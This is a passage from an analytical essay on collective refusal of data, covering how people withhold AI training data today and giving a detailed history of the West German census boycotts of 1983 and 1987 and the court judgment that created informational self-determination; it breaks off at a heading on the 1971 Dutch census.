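# Collective refusal of data: from the West German census boycotts to AI training data

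## What does it mean to refuse data, and what counts as winning?

Collective refusal of data is a form of protest in which many people withhold data, or permission to use it, to change how an organisation collects it. West Germans announced a boycott of the census planned for 1983, and the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before the count was due. When it took place in 1987, some households withheld their forms. Since then, patients have opted out of health databases, website owners have told AI companies to stop copying their pages, and American film actors have struck partly over who may copy their faces and voices. In the newest disputes, people are refusing to supply training data, which is the text, images, sound, video and records that an AI model learns from.

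AI developers need a great deal of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and also lists over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. A novelist with ten books of ordinary length has written perhaps 1.3 million tokens, less than one part in seven million of that text. One person's refusal has almost no effect on a dataset this large. The question is under what conditions refusal by many people changes how AI developers gather training data.

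### Where training data comes from

European Union law now requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The rule is meant partly to help people exercise their legal rights over that data. Who can refuse, and when, varies considerably with the source of the data.

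Much of the text used to train AI models comes from web pages. Developers collect it with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy pages, and according to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) they scrape the majority of available web content. Many also use ready-made archives such as Common Crawl. A website's operator can refuse in advance by putting pages behind a password or by adding an instruction to robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may copy, though crawlers can technically ignore it. A reporter whose articles are on a newspaper's site cannot change that file. A new instruction also might not affect old copies. OpenAI says its crawled material dates from about March 2013 to May 2026, but does not say whether a block added today removes pages it copied years ago.

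Companies collect posts, chats, clicks and corrections from users of their own products. Users can refuse at sign-up, in a settings menu or by leaving, and much depends on the default. An opt-out system lets the company use the data unless the person objects, while an opt-in system requires the person to agree first. OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, subject to their settings and objections. Anthropic wrote in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model that it may use chats when people send feedback or otherwise choose to allow it. Individual users have little bargaining power. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) attribute this to companies acquiring data through billions of small exchanges, in which users give data for a service and little seems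 to be at stake.

Developers get licensed collections by contract, so the party that signs can refuse, usually a publisher or a platform. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only 7 paid the people who had made the material. The discussion site Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google for about $60 million a year under terms of service that those users had already accepted. But at the French newspaper *Le Monde*, the journalists' union had enough leverage to win them a quarter of the licensing revenue.

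Public records are a smaller source and harder to refuse. OpenAI names patent repositories and legal and government resources among the most relevant sites it crawled. The people a record describes can usually refuse only when an official first asks them for the information, and refusing often carries a fine. After that, the office that holds the record decides, unless the law lets people object later, as it does in some health systems.

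Finally, employers can record work. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began putting tracking software on its US employees' computers (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). The software logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes periodic screenshots, and at launch US staff could not opt out, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. An employee acting alone can refuse by turning down the job or quitting, and a union can refuse in bargaining before the recording starts. Sometimes the chance to refuse comes very late, as when the bankrupt Spirit Airlines sold employee records, internal messages and millions of emails to Google for $10 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The flight attendants' union objected, and secured an agreement meant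 to anonymise the data before a judge approved the sale.

For some data, nobody is in a position to refuse. OpenAI generated synthetic data with its own earlier models, and Anthropic drew on physical texts it had acquired. A company does not need an author's consent to buy a printed book. Such sources make substitution easier, meaning that a collector can replace refused data with other data so that the refusal does it little harm.

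### Forms of refusal

Zong and Matias (2023), in *Data Refusal From Below*, define refusal broadly as saying no to how someone collects or uses data. They compare refusals by whose interests a refusal serves, whether it answers a past harm or prevents a future one, how much change it makes possible, and whether it can lighten or spread the penalties that refusers bear. For training data, what the collector keeps afterwards matters just as much.

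| Form | What people do | What the collector still has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-response | Leave a form or request unanswered | Older records, and estimates based on those who replied |
| Opt-out | Object through a procedure that the collector or the law provides | Whatever the procedure does not cover |
| Blocking | Tell crawlers or trackers to stay away, or shut them out | Earlier copies, and copies on other sites |
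| Deletion | Erase data already handed over, or demand its erasure | Models that have already learned from it |
| Leaving a platform | Stop using the service | The account and its history |
| Strike | Stop work together until the other side meets a demand | Past work, and the work of those who carry on |

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "data strike" for withholding or deleting data to reduce what an organisation has available to train and run its systems. It also points out that people easily mistake leaving a service for deleting their data. Researchers who studied people leaving Grindr, a dating app, found that only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their accounts or remove their data. Deleting a photograph does not erase what a model learned from it, but a regulator can order the model deleted too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission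 forced a company to delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

A lawsuit is a different act from refusal. One claimant with a legal right can win a lawsuit while everyone else keeps supplying data, and thousands of people can refuse successfully without going to court. A consumer boycott withholds money from a seller, while a census boycott withholds answers from the state. The two overlap on free platforms, where a user who leaves takes away both data and advertising revenue. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) distinguishes withholding data from altering it to mislead the system. Altering data is sabotage more than refusal, because the collector still receives something.

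### Four routes from refusal to change

A data strike is a refusal meant to make data scarce. It works only if the missing data matters and the collector cannot replace it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that firms can to some extent generate synthetic data, though it cannot fully replace varied real-world material on unusual cases and new fields. A small group with rare data may therefore have more leverage in a data strike than a large group with common data.

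Refusal can also raise the cost of collection. The collector still gets the data, but has to pay for reminders, lawyers, workarounds or licences. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so Vincent and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that competition drives its price towards zero unless something restricts access. OpenAI's account of its partnerships fits this argument. It says that it pays for display rights and non-public archives, and that it does not enter partnerships solely to get publicly available data. News Corp, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, has a deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. Free public collections, however, hold licence prices down by giving buyers an alternative.

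Third, refusal can give a court or regulator a case to decide. Someone fined for leaving a form empty can challenge both the fine and the law that requires the form. The number of people who refuse matters less here, because a judge can rule for everybody on one person's complaint. Mass refusal may still help by showing that the complaint is widespread.

The last route is political or commercial embarrassment, which can work even if the refusal removes no data. The petition against Meta's tracking software gathered about 1,500 employee signatures, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. That is about 2% of the workforce, based on the article's figures for Meta's job cuts. Losing 2% of the keystrokes would hardly have hurt the project, but weeks of stories about a company spying on its own staff plausibly did.

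### Four outcomes

"Winning" covers outcomes of very different worth, and four terms keep them apart.

- **Halt:** collection stops for a time. Meta paused its tracking programme in June 2026, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.
- **Concession:** refusers get a new choice. Earlier that month Meta had let staff stop the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.
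- **Binding rule:** a law, judgment or contract binds the collector. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and compensation safeguards for digital replicas of performers in 2023, an example that appears in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026).
- **Verified change:** outside evidence shows that practice changed. If auditors searched a new training set for pages whose owners had blocked crawlers, and found none, that would count.

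The example of verified change is hypothetical because outsiders can seldom look inside a training set, and the European summaries have not helped much so far. AIAL, an Irish research group, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those who used Common Crawl did not state which version, so a site owner cannot look up whether a given page was in it. AIAL blames box-ticking by the companies. That seems partly fair, but the Commission's own form asks only for a narrative summary of the top domains and, to protect trade secrets, does not require the exact mix. Developers who don't meet even the form's requirements risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

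The outcomes do not form a fixed ranking from least to most successful either. A halt can end quietly after a month, and a company can sign a binding rule and then break it.

### When a protest comes first, did it cause the change?

Meta's pause followed two months of protest by its staff, but from these reports the immediate cause appears to have been a leak. Washenko reported that Meta stopped after sensitive data from the programme had become visible to the whole company, and Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, gave the same reason. By September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), from Business Standard, cited both the protests and the leak. The protest better explains Meta's earlier concession, which came after weeks of pushback and directly addressed the complaint, although Entrepreneur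 also mentions a more mundane grievance, that the tracker used so much data that it drove up employees' internet use at home.

The two causes may also have worked together. RTÉ reported that staff had already warned on internal forums that the software could capture passwords, immigration status and health information. The leak then confirmed a complaint that was well known inside the company. If staff had complained less, Meta might have fixed the access settings and carried on, but nobody outside the company can check that.

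Evidence that a protest changed a collector's practice should start with dates. If the collector had settled on the change before the protest began, the protest did not cause it. Internal minutes, or a court judgment that gives its reasons, are better evidence than a press statement, because a company may prefer to credit its security team when its staff forced the decision, or its users when a regulator was pressing it. A comparison is stronger still, such as one between two countries where the same collector operates but people refused in only one. If practice changed equally in both, the refusal probably did little.

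Each route should also leave different evidence. Scarcity should lead to worse models or purchases of replacement data, and higher costs should appear as licence fees or delays. A legal case leaves a judgment that addresses the refusers' complaint. Embarrassment is the hardest to identify, since its main sign is a decision made soon after bad publicity, with hardly any data lost.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss refusals that seem to have achieved nothing. In their 2021 framework, Vincent and colleagues count a threat to withhold data as a use of leverage, and a developer that expects a revolt may drop a plan before the public hears of it. Such cases are rarely recorded, so loud protests and visible retreats are overrepresented among the known ones. Disputes that reached a court are also better documented, because courts publish their reasons, as West Germany's constitutional court did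 in the census dispute, and companies seldom do.

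## What happened in the West German census boycotts of 1983 and 1987?

West Germany had not counted its population since 1970. A new census was due in 1981, but the federal government and the states spent two years arguing over who would pay for it. In March 1982 all the major parties in parliament voted to hold a count the following spring. The historian Larry Frohman found that nobody had challenged the census in principle up to then (*Archiv für Sozialgeschichte*, 2012). Privacy commissioners had pointed out problems with the draft law, but their criticism became sharp only after the protests began.

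Answering was compulsory, and refusal carried a fine. The questions were milder than in 1970 and rather dull, such as how people heated their homes and how they got to work. But within a year of the vote, hundreds of groups were preparing to refuse.

### The threatened boycott of 1983

The first call to boycott the census came in September 1982 from the War Resisters' International, a pacifist organisation. Its members resented having to answer questions from a government that would not tell them where its nuclear missiles were. Few people responded, but nearly every later group borrowed the slogan, "Politicians ask – but citizens do not answer!"

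The movement began at a meeting in Hamburg about the personnel databases that employers were then introducing. A woman there mentioned that the authorities had summoned her to work as a census taker, and the others quickly saw how explosive the subject was. Some of their first worries were practical. The census could expose men who claimed to live in West Berlin to avoid the draft, and landlords could use its figures on average rents to charge more. By the beginning of March 1983, the Hamburg coordinating office counted 400 boycott groups across the country. In April, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* reported 500, with tens of thousands of protesters.

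The boycott groups ran stalls, printed leaflets and passed on tips for obstructing the count while staying just within the law. One tip was to supply every answer in a letter written in tiny Cyrillic script. Another, worded as a warning in leaflets, was that computers could not read a form that had been soaked in the bath.

### What people feared

Almost all the controversial provisions were in section 9 of the law, which set out who could see the answers. Residents had to register their address with the local authority, and section 9 let local officials compare the census forms with the residents' register and correct the register where the two differed. Parliament had added a promise that nobody would be disadvantaged by their answers, but an official who learned from a form that someone was living in the town unregistered was unlikely to forget it. Munich made matters worse by offering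 census takers a bonus for each unregistered resident they found, and twice as much if the resident was a foreigner.

Section 9 also allowed the statistical offices to send individual records, without names, to ministries and to agencies that the ministries chose. Frohman thinks parliament did not intend the police, the tax authorities or the intelligence services to receive them, but the wording did not rule this out. Protesters called the Federal Statistical Office a "data supermarket". Local governments could also receive records with names for their own statistics.

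Leaving out the name gave little protection. If a record described a widowed 43-year-old dentist in a small district, anyone with another file giving her name, age and occupation could match the two and read the rest of her answers. Matching by hand was slow enough to protect most people in earlier censuses, but by 1983 a computer could do it quickly, and the police and tax offices had the files to match against. The questions also began on the back of the sheet that identified the head of the household, so the answers stayed attached to names until officials destroyed the paper. After the 1970 census, that had taken ten years.

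Many leaflets compared the census to Nazi registration. A journalists' union wrote to the interior minister of the state of Hesse that a central computer holding data on more than 60 million people would give a dictatorship's political police powers the Gestapo could only have dreamed of. Gay groups recalled the police's old "pink lists" of homosexuals and urged their members to join the boycott. During the 1983 boycott, Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth wrote a book on how the Nazis had used population statistics in their racial policies, and it shaped much of the public argument. Later historians have questioned how useful the Nazi census of 1939 was for persecution, since much of it was out of date before officials had finished processing it.

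Frohman argues that computers mattered more to the protesters than the Nazi past did. The federal police had been linking the files of the state forces in one system since 1972, and the government was about to introduce a machine-readable identity card. Frohman's argument seems right, at least for the legal objections, because earlier post-war censuses had been much the same and caused no comparable protest, even though memories of the dictatorship were fresher then.

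### The injunction

Officials at first treated the boycott as a police matter. Publicly urging people to break the law was an offence, so police closed stalls and confiscated leaflets, while cities refused to let boycott groups use public rooms and pressed banks to close the groups' accounts. There was also some violence on the boycott side, including the bombing of the registry office in Braunschweig on 11 April.

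Liberal and conservative opponents mostly went to court instead. The Federal Constitutional Court received 102 formal complaints and 1,121 less formal petitions, and chose two of the complaints for a hearing. One came from the Hamburg lawyers Maja Stadler-Euler and Gisela Wild. The other came from Gunther von Mirbach, a local official of the Young Conservatives, who described himself as "certainly no opponent of the state".

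Wild asked for an immediate injunction, arguing that wrongly allowing the census would do more harm than wrongly stopping it. If the judges let it go ahead and later found it unconstitutional, the state would already have everyone's answers, and nobody could know what had become of them. If they stopped it and later found it lawful, the public would only trust the law more. On 13 April, two weeks before census day, all eight judges voted to suspend the disputed parts of section 9. Five of them thought this was not enough and halted the whole census.

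Before the count, local officials had been waiting to send out fines in bulk, but once the judges halted the census, there was no form to refuse. The 1983 boycott was therefore never carried out, and no one can say how many of the tens of thousands who had threatened it would have gone through with it. *taz*, the left-wing newspaper that spoke for the movement, was annoyed with the judges and complained that one more month of protest would have led people to reject large-scale statistical surveys altogether.

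In a survey for the federal interior ministry in autumn 1983, 45% of respondents disagreed that everyone should complete the census form. Among supporters of the governing coalition, the share was 27.5% for the liberal FDP and 30.7% for the conservative CDU/CSU. Half of all respondents opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information. That share was 31.4% among FDP supporters, 40% among CDU/CSU supporters, 60% among Social Democrats and 92% among Greens. The survey took place some six months after the country's highest court had stopped the census, when disagreeing carried no penalty, so 45% is not an estimate of how many people would have paid a fine.

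In December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted a full census in principle. But it struck down the comparison of census data with local population registers and the disputed transfers of data to other authorities, because they violated a new right to informational self-determination.

### The boycott of 1987

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved a revised law in September 1985, and census day was set for 25 May 1987. Civil liberties groups met in December 1986 to revive the boycott, and by the end of April 1987 there were about 1,000 local groups, twice as many as in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can't Count on Citizenry at Census Time* reported that about 40% of people in a trial census in Stuttgart had refused to cooperate fully. Cities were struggling to find census takers. West Berlin needed 20,000 and had 5,000, while Hamburg had 3,000 of the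 13,000 it wanted.

This time the boycott had the support of a party, the Greens, who had won 8.3% of the vote in January 1987. They had money, offices and the only nationwide organisation among the boycott groups. Their members of parliament wore boycott buttons to the first session and then posed with a banner outside the building, for which the Bonn police fined them 8,400 Deutschmarks (DM). The Greens also introduced a bill to cancel the census, which the Bundestag rejected by a large majority on 7 May, according to the Bundesregierung's *Mängel bei der Durchführung der Volkszählung und ihre Folgen* (1987), the federal government's written reply to questions from the Greens.

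The groups disagreed about what counted as a boycott. In the "hard" version, people refused to take the form or handed it in at a collection point run by the movement. The Greens hoped that quickly collecting many forms would prove the census had failed and encourage people who feared fines. A national meeting of 250 to 300 activists adopted this plan on 26 April. One group in Bochum complained that the plan turned local activists into messengers for the Greens and left them to face the penalties alone.

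In practice, many Greens chose a "soft" boycott, called the *Schummellinie*, or cheating line. They delayed, sent queries, and gave false answers plausible enough to pass the checks. Petra Kelly, one of the best-known Greens, asked the Bonn census office to answer 125 detailed questions before she decided whether to complete her form. Supporters expected that if enough people did this, it would overwhelm the census offices and make the results useless. Opponents replied that soft boycotters had accepted in principle that the state could question them, and that officials would deal with them one by one.

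The hard line had its own weakness, since a party in parliament was telling citizens to break a law that most people now considered constitutional. The Greens' own legal staff accepted majority rule and argued, a little awkwardly, that the boycott was a struggle for full recognition of the right the court had announced in 1983. Otto Schily, a prominent Green who had backed the first boycott, opposed the second. Support was largely confined to the left and the alternative scene, and the moderate middle classes who had gone to court in 1983 mostly stayed away.

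### Raids, fines and files

The authorities went much further in 1987 than in 1983. In the state of Rhineland-Palatinate alone, police carried out at least 150 raids on homes, offices and print shops. In Berlin, prosecutors tried to confiscate the post of 20 boycott organisations. When Bremen's government voted not to take part in the census, the courts forced it to. Some opponents robbed census takers of their papers, bombed the registry office in Leverkusen and tried to bomb the statistical office in Oberhausen. The interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, spoke of terrorists and those who paved the way for them.

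Police also entered boycotters in the national police information system, on the theory that terrorists start with small offences. The protesters had warned that the census itself would feed police files. The federal privacy commissioner, Alfred Einwag, later examined the 21,000 names in the file. More than half were there for minor damage to property, which included snipping the code number off a census form. He concluded that about three quarters were there for minor offences that did not belong in the system without other evidence.

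For most boycotters, the decisive pressure was a letter demanding money. The Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung 1987* (1988), an attack on the census in a civil liberties association's journal, describes a woman on welfare in Lower Saxony who had a 350 DM penalty deducted from her benefits. Officials threatened a working mother with detention and offered to look after her two small children at the public order office while she was detained. Elsewhere, penalties exceeded 5,000 DM. Cities had a financial reason to persist because officials estimated that they would lose 3,000 DM in federal funds for each uncounted person.

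Freiburg, a university town, shows how the pressure worked. In mid-August the city sent formal demands to 11,630 people, about 18% of those who had to answer. The number still holding out fell to 6,000 by mid-September and 2,800 by mid-November, according to the Humanistische Union's *Volkszählung und »innere Sicherheit«* (1988), a left-wing critique of the boycott's tactics. The critique puts the last group at under 3%, though 2,800 is a little over 4% of the August base. Many of them asked the courts for protection, and the local administrative court rejected 1,000 applications in ten days with identical wording.

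This time the Federal Constitutional Court did not help the boycotters. From the day after the census until December, a panel of three judges declined one complaint after another. It did not consider a full count with compulsory answers disproportionate. The judges thought that opponents who warned of re-identification had ignored the practical obstacles to it, such as data security and the need for additional information about the person. Frohman considers the court's refusals that became known in early October a serious blow to a movement already worn down by fines. At the end of that month the Bavarian Greens observed that most boycotters had eventually completed the form in one way or another.

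### How many people refused?

The published figures differ widely. Most of the official ones come from the Bundesregierung's (1988) census report to parliament. The highest estimate is in an open letter of 5 November 1987 that the political scientist Wolf-Dieter Narr wrote for a civil rights committee, published as the Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief an alle diejenigen, die sich nicht ohne weiteres »volkszählen« ließen* (1988).

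| When | Figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | About 40% | People not fully cooperating in the Stuttgart trial census | Los Angeles Times |
| Just before census day | 2% | People telling a pollster they would not take part | Bundesregierung |
| November 1987 | Well over 10% | People resisting in any way, including by useless answers | Humanistische Union |
| End of 1987 | Over 98% | Official participation nationwide | Bundesregierung |
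| End of 1987 | 3 to 9% | Forms still outstanding in Berlin, Bremen and Hamburg | Bundesregierung |
| Spring 1988 | Under 1% | Remaining boycotters in most cities | Frohman |

Several of these figures are compatible. Participation of just over 98% in a country of about 61 million leaves up to 1.2 million people missing, and the critics' count at that time was "over a million". They also reported 150,000 missing personal forms in Hamburg, which roughly matches the government's 9% for the city. Some forms were outstanding because people were away or had moved rather than because they refused, and Freiburg's figures show that some refusals did not last.

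The Stuttgart figure is hard to compare with the others because it comes from a trial census, which put far less pressure on people than the real one, and "not fully cooperating" could cover a person who skipped a single question. Narr offered no count to support his estimate of well over 10%, and he was trying to persuade exhausted boycotters that they could stop with honour. He advised them to let the boycott run out in the manner of the good soldier Schweik, the hero of a Czech novel who obeys orders so earnestly that nothing works. The hard boycott probably ended with around 1% of the population, perhaps less, after reaching much higher levels for a few months in university towns and large cities.

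### Were the completed forms any good?

A soft boycott doesn't show up in participation figures, because people who cheated on their forms still count as participants. It could only show up in the quality of the answers, which the two sides described very differently.

In August 1987 the federal government reported error rates of 10 to 14% among forms returned by post in Berlin and Hamburg. In Schleswig-Holstein 9% of forms had slight defects and only 1% of the answers were wrong. Many of the errors were trivial, such as using a ballpoint pen instead of the required pencil. By February 1988 the government judged the returns as good as those from the 1970 census and saw no sign of deliberate falsification on a notable scale.

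Critics reported that in the larger cities of Baden-Württemberg, which received more than half their forms by post, between 40 and 60% of posted forms were wrong or incomplete. In Bremen the head of the statistical office put the overall error rate at about 20%. The figures differ partly because a form with one blank box counts as "incomplete" until a clerk telephones and fills it in. The most dramatic claim, that total error exceeded 25%, is not convincing. It adds together 5% for refusals, over 10% for false answers and an allowance for the data going out of date by 1989, which happens to any census data with or without a boycott.

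Neither side could prove its case about falsified answers, partly because of the privacy rules. The law allowed a follow-up survey of only 0.2% of respondents, and it could not ask again about religion, livelihood, training or occupational status. The government's scientific advisers wanted to compare individual answers with later interviews, as earlier censuses had done, but data protection rules prevented it. They complained that this contradicted their assigned task. Someone who invented a believable journey to work would therefore pass every check, so the official finding of little deliberate falsification is weaker than it sounds.

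Still, little evidence supports the claim that the data was scrap, and even the left-wing critique in the same journal called that claim doubtful. The Federal Statistical Office (Statistisches Bundesamt) was franker about its difficulties in *Volkszählung 1987* (1992), its review of the count. Posted forms had often needed follow-up, and people could withhold other household members' names from the census taker, which may have prevented an exact count of households in big cities. The office also suspected that it had missed people in barracks, prisons and hospitals. It blamed these problems mainly on the new legal rules, which suggests that these safeguards did more damage than the soft boycott.

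### How the registers filled the gaps

The state could count people who still refused, because Section 11 of the 1987 law allowed census offices to complete missing forms with a few details from the residents' register. A census taker or the office first had to establish beyond doubt that the person existed, and officials normally used the register for refusers only after the penalties had failed. By early 1988 these additions made up well under 1% of the material that had reached the state statistical offices. Zimmermann could therefore announce that nearly 100% of the population had taken part, a claim Frohman calls technically correct.

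In 1987, officials used the register to fill gaps in the census, the reverse of the 1983 plan to correct the register with census data, which had caused such alarm. This worked because they mainly needed an accurate number of inhabitants. They could use the register to count people who refused, but it didn't contain their journeys to work or their qualifications.

The registers were not very accurate either. West Berlin's listed 1,881,000 inhabitants, about 133,000 fewer than the census found. This hardly mattered when officials had to look up fewer than one person in a hundred, but the register would have been a poor substitute if a third of the city had not answered.

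## What did the census protests change, and what caused the change?

Most of the protests' gains came before West German households refused their forms in 1987. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the most disputed parts of the first census law and set general limits on what the state may do with personal information. It is hard to say how much credit the protesters can take for this, because the people who brought the case had gone to court instead of boycotting.

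### The right the court announced

The complainants relied on several constitutional rights, and the court rejected most of their arguments. The state could require people to state their religion, because the constitution makes an exception for official statistics. Questions about a flat did not violate the right to the inviolability of the home, since no official had to enter it. Answers about jobs and rents were facts, not opinions, so freedom of expression did not apply. That left the general right of personality, which German judges derive from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development.

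Judges had until then treated privacy as an inner space around the person. In 1969, ruling on a sample survey called the microcensus, the court had protected that space but allowed questions about outward behaviour. As Frohman explains in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's yearbook, this approach could not deal with facts that are harmless on their own, such as how someone travels to work, but revealing in combination.

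In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped classifying information by how intimate it was and asked what officials could do with it. A computer can keep a record indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other files into a nearly complete profile of a person, who has little chance to check or correct it. The court concluded that no personal data could be considered insignificant any longer.

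It then explained that this threatens freedom because people cannot plan or decide freely when they cannot tell what others know about them. Someone who suspects that officials record unusual behaviour will try not to stand out, and someone who expects them to note who attends a demonstration may stay at home. The court thought this also harmed democracy, which depends on citizens taking part. On this argument, the worry alone does damage, even if no official misuses a file. The court therefore gave each person the authority to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their personal data, and called this informational self-determination.

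The right had limits from the start. The court refused to treat personal data as something a person owns outright, because information about people also describes the society they live in. The state may restrict the right if it meets four conditions:

- It has an overriding public interest.
- It acts under a constitutional statute that lets citizens see clearly when and how far the restriction applies.
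- The restriction is proportionate, meaning that it serves its purpose, goes no further than necessary and does not burden people out of proportion to the benefit.
- The legislature provides organisational and procedural safeguards, such as rules on deletion and oversight by independent data protection officers.

The conditions are strictest when an authority wants information about a particular person. If a tax or benefits office demands information, the legislature has to define the purpose precisely, and the office may collect only what that purpose requires. It may not store identifiable data for purposes not yet defined.

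The court accepted that statisticians cannot specify every use of census data in advance, because they don't know what planners will want from it several years later. It allowed them to collect data for open-ended use, but required them to keep identifiable answers secret, store names and addresses separately from the other answers, and anonymize the answers as soon as possible.

The judges also had a practical reason for the secrecy. A census needs truthful answers, and they thought people would give them only if they trusted the statistical offices to protect their answers. Without that trust, they warned, people would become less willing to cooperate. The court treated the prospect of widespread non-cooperation as a reason for stronger privacy rules, though it never endorsed refusal.

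### What fell and what survived

The court objected that section 9(1) of the 1983 law, on correcting the residents' register, tried "to combine what is generally incompatible", namely statistics and administration. Registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so people filling in a form could not foresee who would use their answers. The judges did not think parliament's promise to protect people from disadvantage was enough.

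The court declared sections 9(1), 9(2) and 9(3) void. It rejected section 9(2), on transfers to ministries, and section 9(3), on transfers to municipalities, mainly because they left unclear whether the recipients could use the records for administration or only for statistics. On the transfers to ministries, the court agreed with the protesters that leaving out names gave little protection. It upheld section 9(4), which let researchers in public service receive records without names or addresses.

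The questions and the duty to answer them remained, but the court required parliament to add safeguards before holding a census. Officials had to tell people their rights in writing, including which answers were voluntary. Many people did not know, for example, that they could return the form by post or in a sealed envelope. Officials could not send census takers to work close to their own homes or appoint anyone whose job created a conflict of interest. Parliament also had to set rules for deleting names and addresses instead of leaving this entirely to the authorities.

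Some protesters had objected to any full count of the population, but on this point the court sided with the government. It accepted that voluntary sample surveys were still too prone to error. It also rejected taking the information from existing registers, because officials would have to link files on particular people, which would be no less intrusive than asking them. The judges based these findings on the methods available in 1983, and told parliament to check whether a full count was still justified before holding another.

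### From the judgment to the 1987 count

While the new census law was still a draft, the government briefly seemed ready to let the cities use individual records more freely, as they wanted. Frohman reports that it backed down when the privacy commissioners objected, because none of the parties wanted another defeat in court.

The law went further than the judgment required by barring all transfers of individual records to ministries. The court would have allowed some for statistical purposes, given a clear legal basis and proper protection. The Statistisches Bundesamt's official publicity leaflet, *Datenschutz bei der Volkszählung*, described the ban as the constitutionally safe course. Municipalities could receive records only without names and addresses, and only if they kept their statistics office separate from the rest of the administration. Anyone who re-identified people from the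 processed records faced a fine or up to a year in prison. The law also dropped the comparison with the residents' register.

Many of the protesters wanted smaller surveys to replace the compulsory count, but they did not get them. At a parliamentary hearing on the related microcensus law in February 1985, almost every expert opposed the idea. The president of the Federal Statistical Office argued that the boycott made compulsory answers more necessary because it threatened the quality of the results.

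It is less certain that officials followed the new rules. Frohman, drawing on reports by state privacy commissioners, concludes that officials widely and intentionally ignored the precautions during the count. The Federal Statistical Office's 1992 review gives a more favorable account of what happened after the forms reached the state statistical offices. Staff had to set up separate rooms for papers with names on them. They could not check odd results in the finished tables against the original forms, because the law had required them to destroy the forms early. Smaller towns could not produce new figures for individual districts later, because the house numbers had been deleted.

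The office wanted looser rules and had a motive to stress the burden. Its review is also self-reported, so it does not verify the change. Still, the office's complaint that it no longer has the data is more believable than a promise to delete the data would be.

The judgment affected much more than the census. Over the following years, lawmakers had to revise the police laws and the rules on statistics, archives, passports, identity cards, residents' registers and criminal procedure. A revised federal data protection law followed in 1990. In 2008 the court extended the right to cover the confidentiality and integrity of people's computer systems, and in 2010 it struck down a law on the blanket retention of telecommunications data.

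Frohman believes the judgment saved the data protection laws of the 1970s from becoming ineffective through neglect under Helmut Kohl's government. He also notes that the new laws disappointed many people, who thought they merely legalised long-standing, intrusive police practices. These views can both be true, because the state now had to justify and define its data collection in law, but did not always collect less as a result.

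### Did the boycott cause the judgment?

The lawsuits were the direct cause. The court normally hears a complaint against a law only after officials have applied it to the person complaining. It made an exception because the government planned to enforce the census against everyone within a very short time, and people would have had to make decisions they could not reverse. So nobody had to refuse a form or pay a fine for the court to hear the case.

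Much of the judgment's reasoning was also older than the protest. The legal scholar Wilhelm Steinmüller had argued for a constitutional right of this kind in a 1971 report for the interior ministry. The presiding judge, Ernst Benda, had written in 1974 that the spread of personal data was eroding the private sphere. Frohman credits Benda with the deciding vote to halt the census in April 1983. One of the judgment's best-known passages, on citizens who no longer know who knows what about them, follows the argument of the jurist Adalbert Podlech almost word for word.

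Yet these ideas and the privacy commissioners' warnings had been around for years without stopping the census law. Protest then turned privacy into a national issue within about three months. Near the start of their reasons, the judges wrote that the census had caused concern "even among law-abiding citizens" who accepted that the state needs information. They blamed this concern partly on misconceptions and partly on the failure to inform people early enough. The court's abridged English text does not mention the boycott. The judges seem to have been more impressed by worried citizens who would probably have filled in the form than by the boycotters.

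Before the court stepped in, the protest had won only modest concessions. In March 1983 the privacy commissioners proposed a list of precautions, and interior ministry officials agreed to most of them. But they kept the register comparison and refused to postpone the census.

A comparison of four German censuses suggests how protest and law worked together.

| Census | Use of the residents' registers | Protest | Result |
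| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | Officials could correct them from census forms | Nothing comparable to 1983 | The count went ahead |
| 1983 | Officials could correct them from census forms | Hundreds of boycott groups | The court halted the count and banned the practice |
| 1987 | Officials could only use them to organise the count and fill gaps | About 1,000 boycott groups | The court declined the complaints |
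| 2011 | Statisticians took the population figures from them | Very little | The court declined a complaint |

The census laws of 1970 and 1983 had the same central flaw, but the court acted only in 1983, the year of the mass protest. In 1987 there were twice as many protest groups, but parliament had removed the flaw and the court declined to intervene. Protest seems to have mattered when it drew attention to a real legal flaw. Four cases cannot prove this, and the technology also changed from punched cards to computers between the first two.

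The threatened boycott contributed to the 1983 judgment through publicity, which made the lawsuits more urgent and probably more numerous. Nobody had yet withheld any data, so withholding played no part. When people did refuse in 1987, they didn't stop the count or change the law. Frohman calls the judgment a mixed blessing for the protesters, and it did make their second campaign harder once parliament had followed the court's instructions.

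### The Dutch census of 1971

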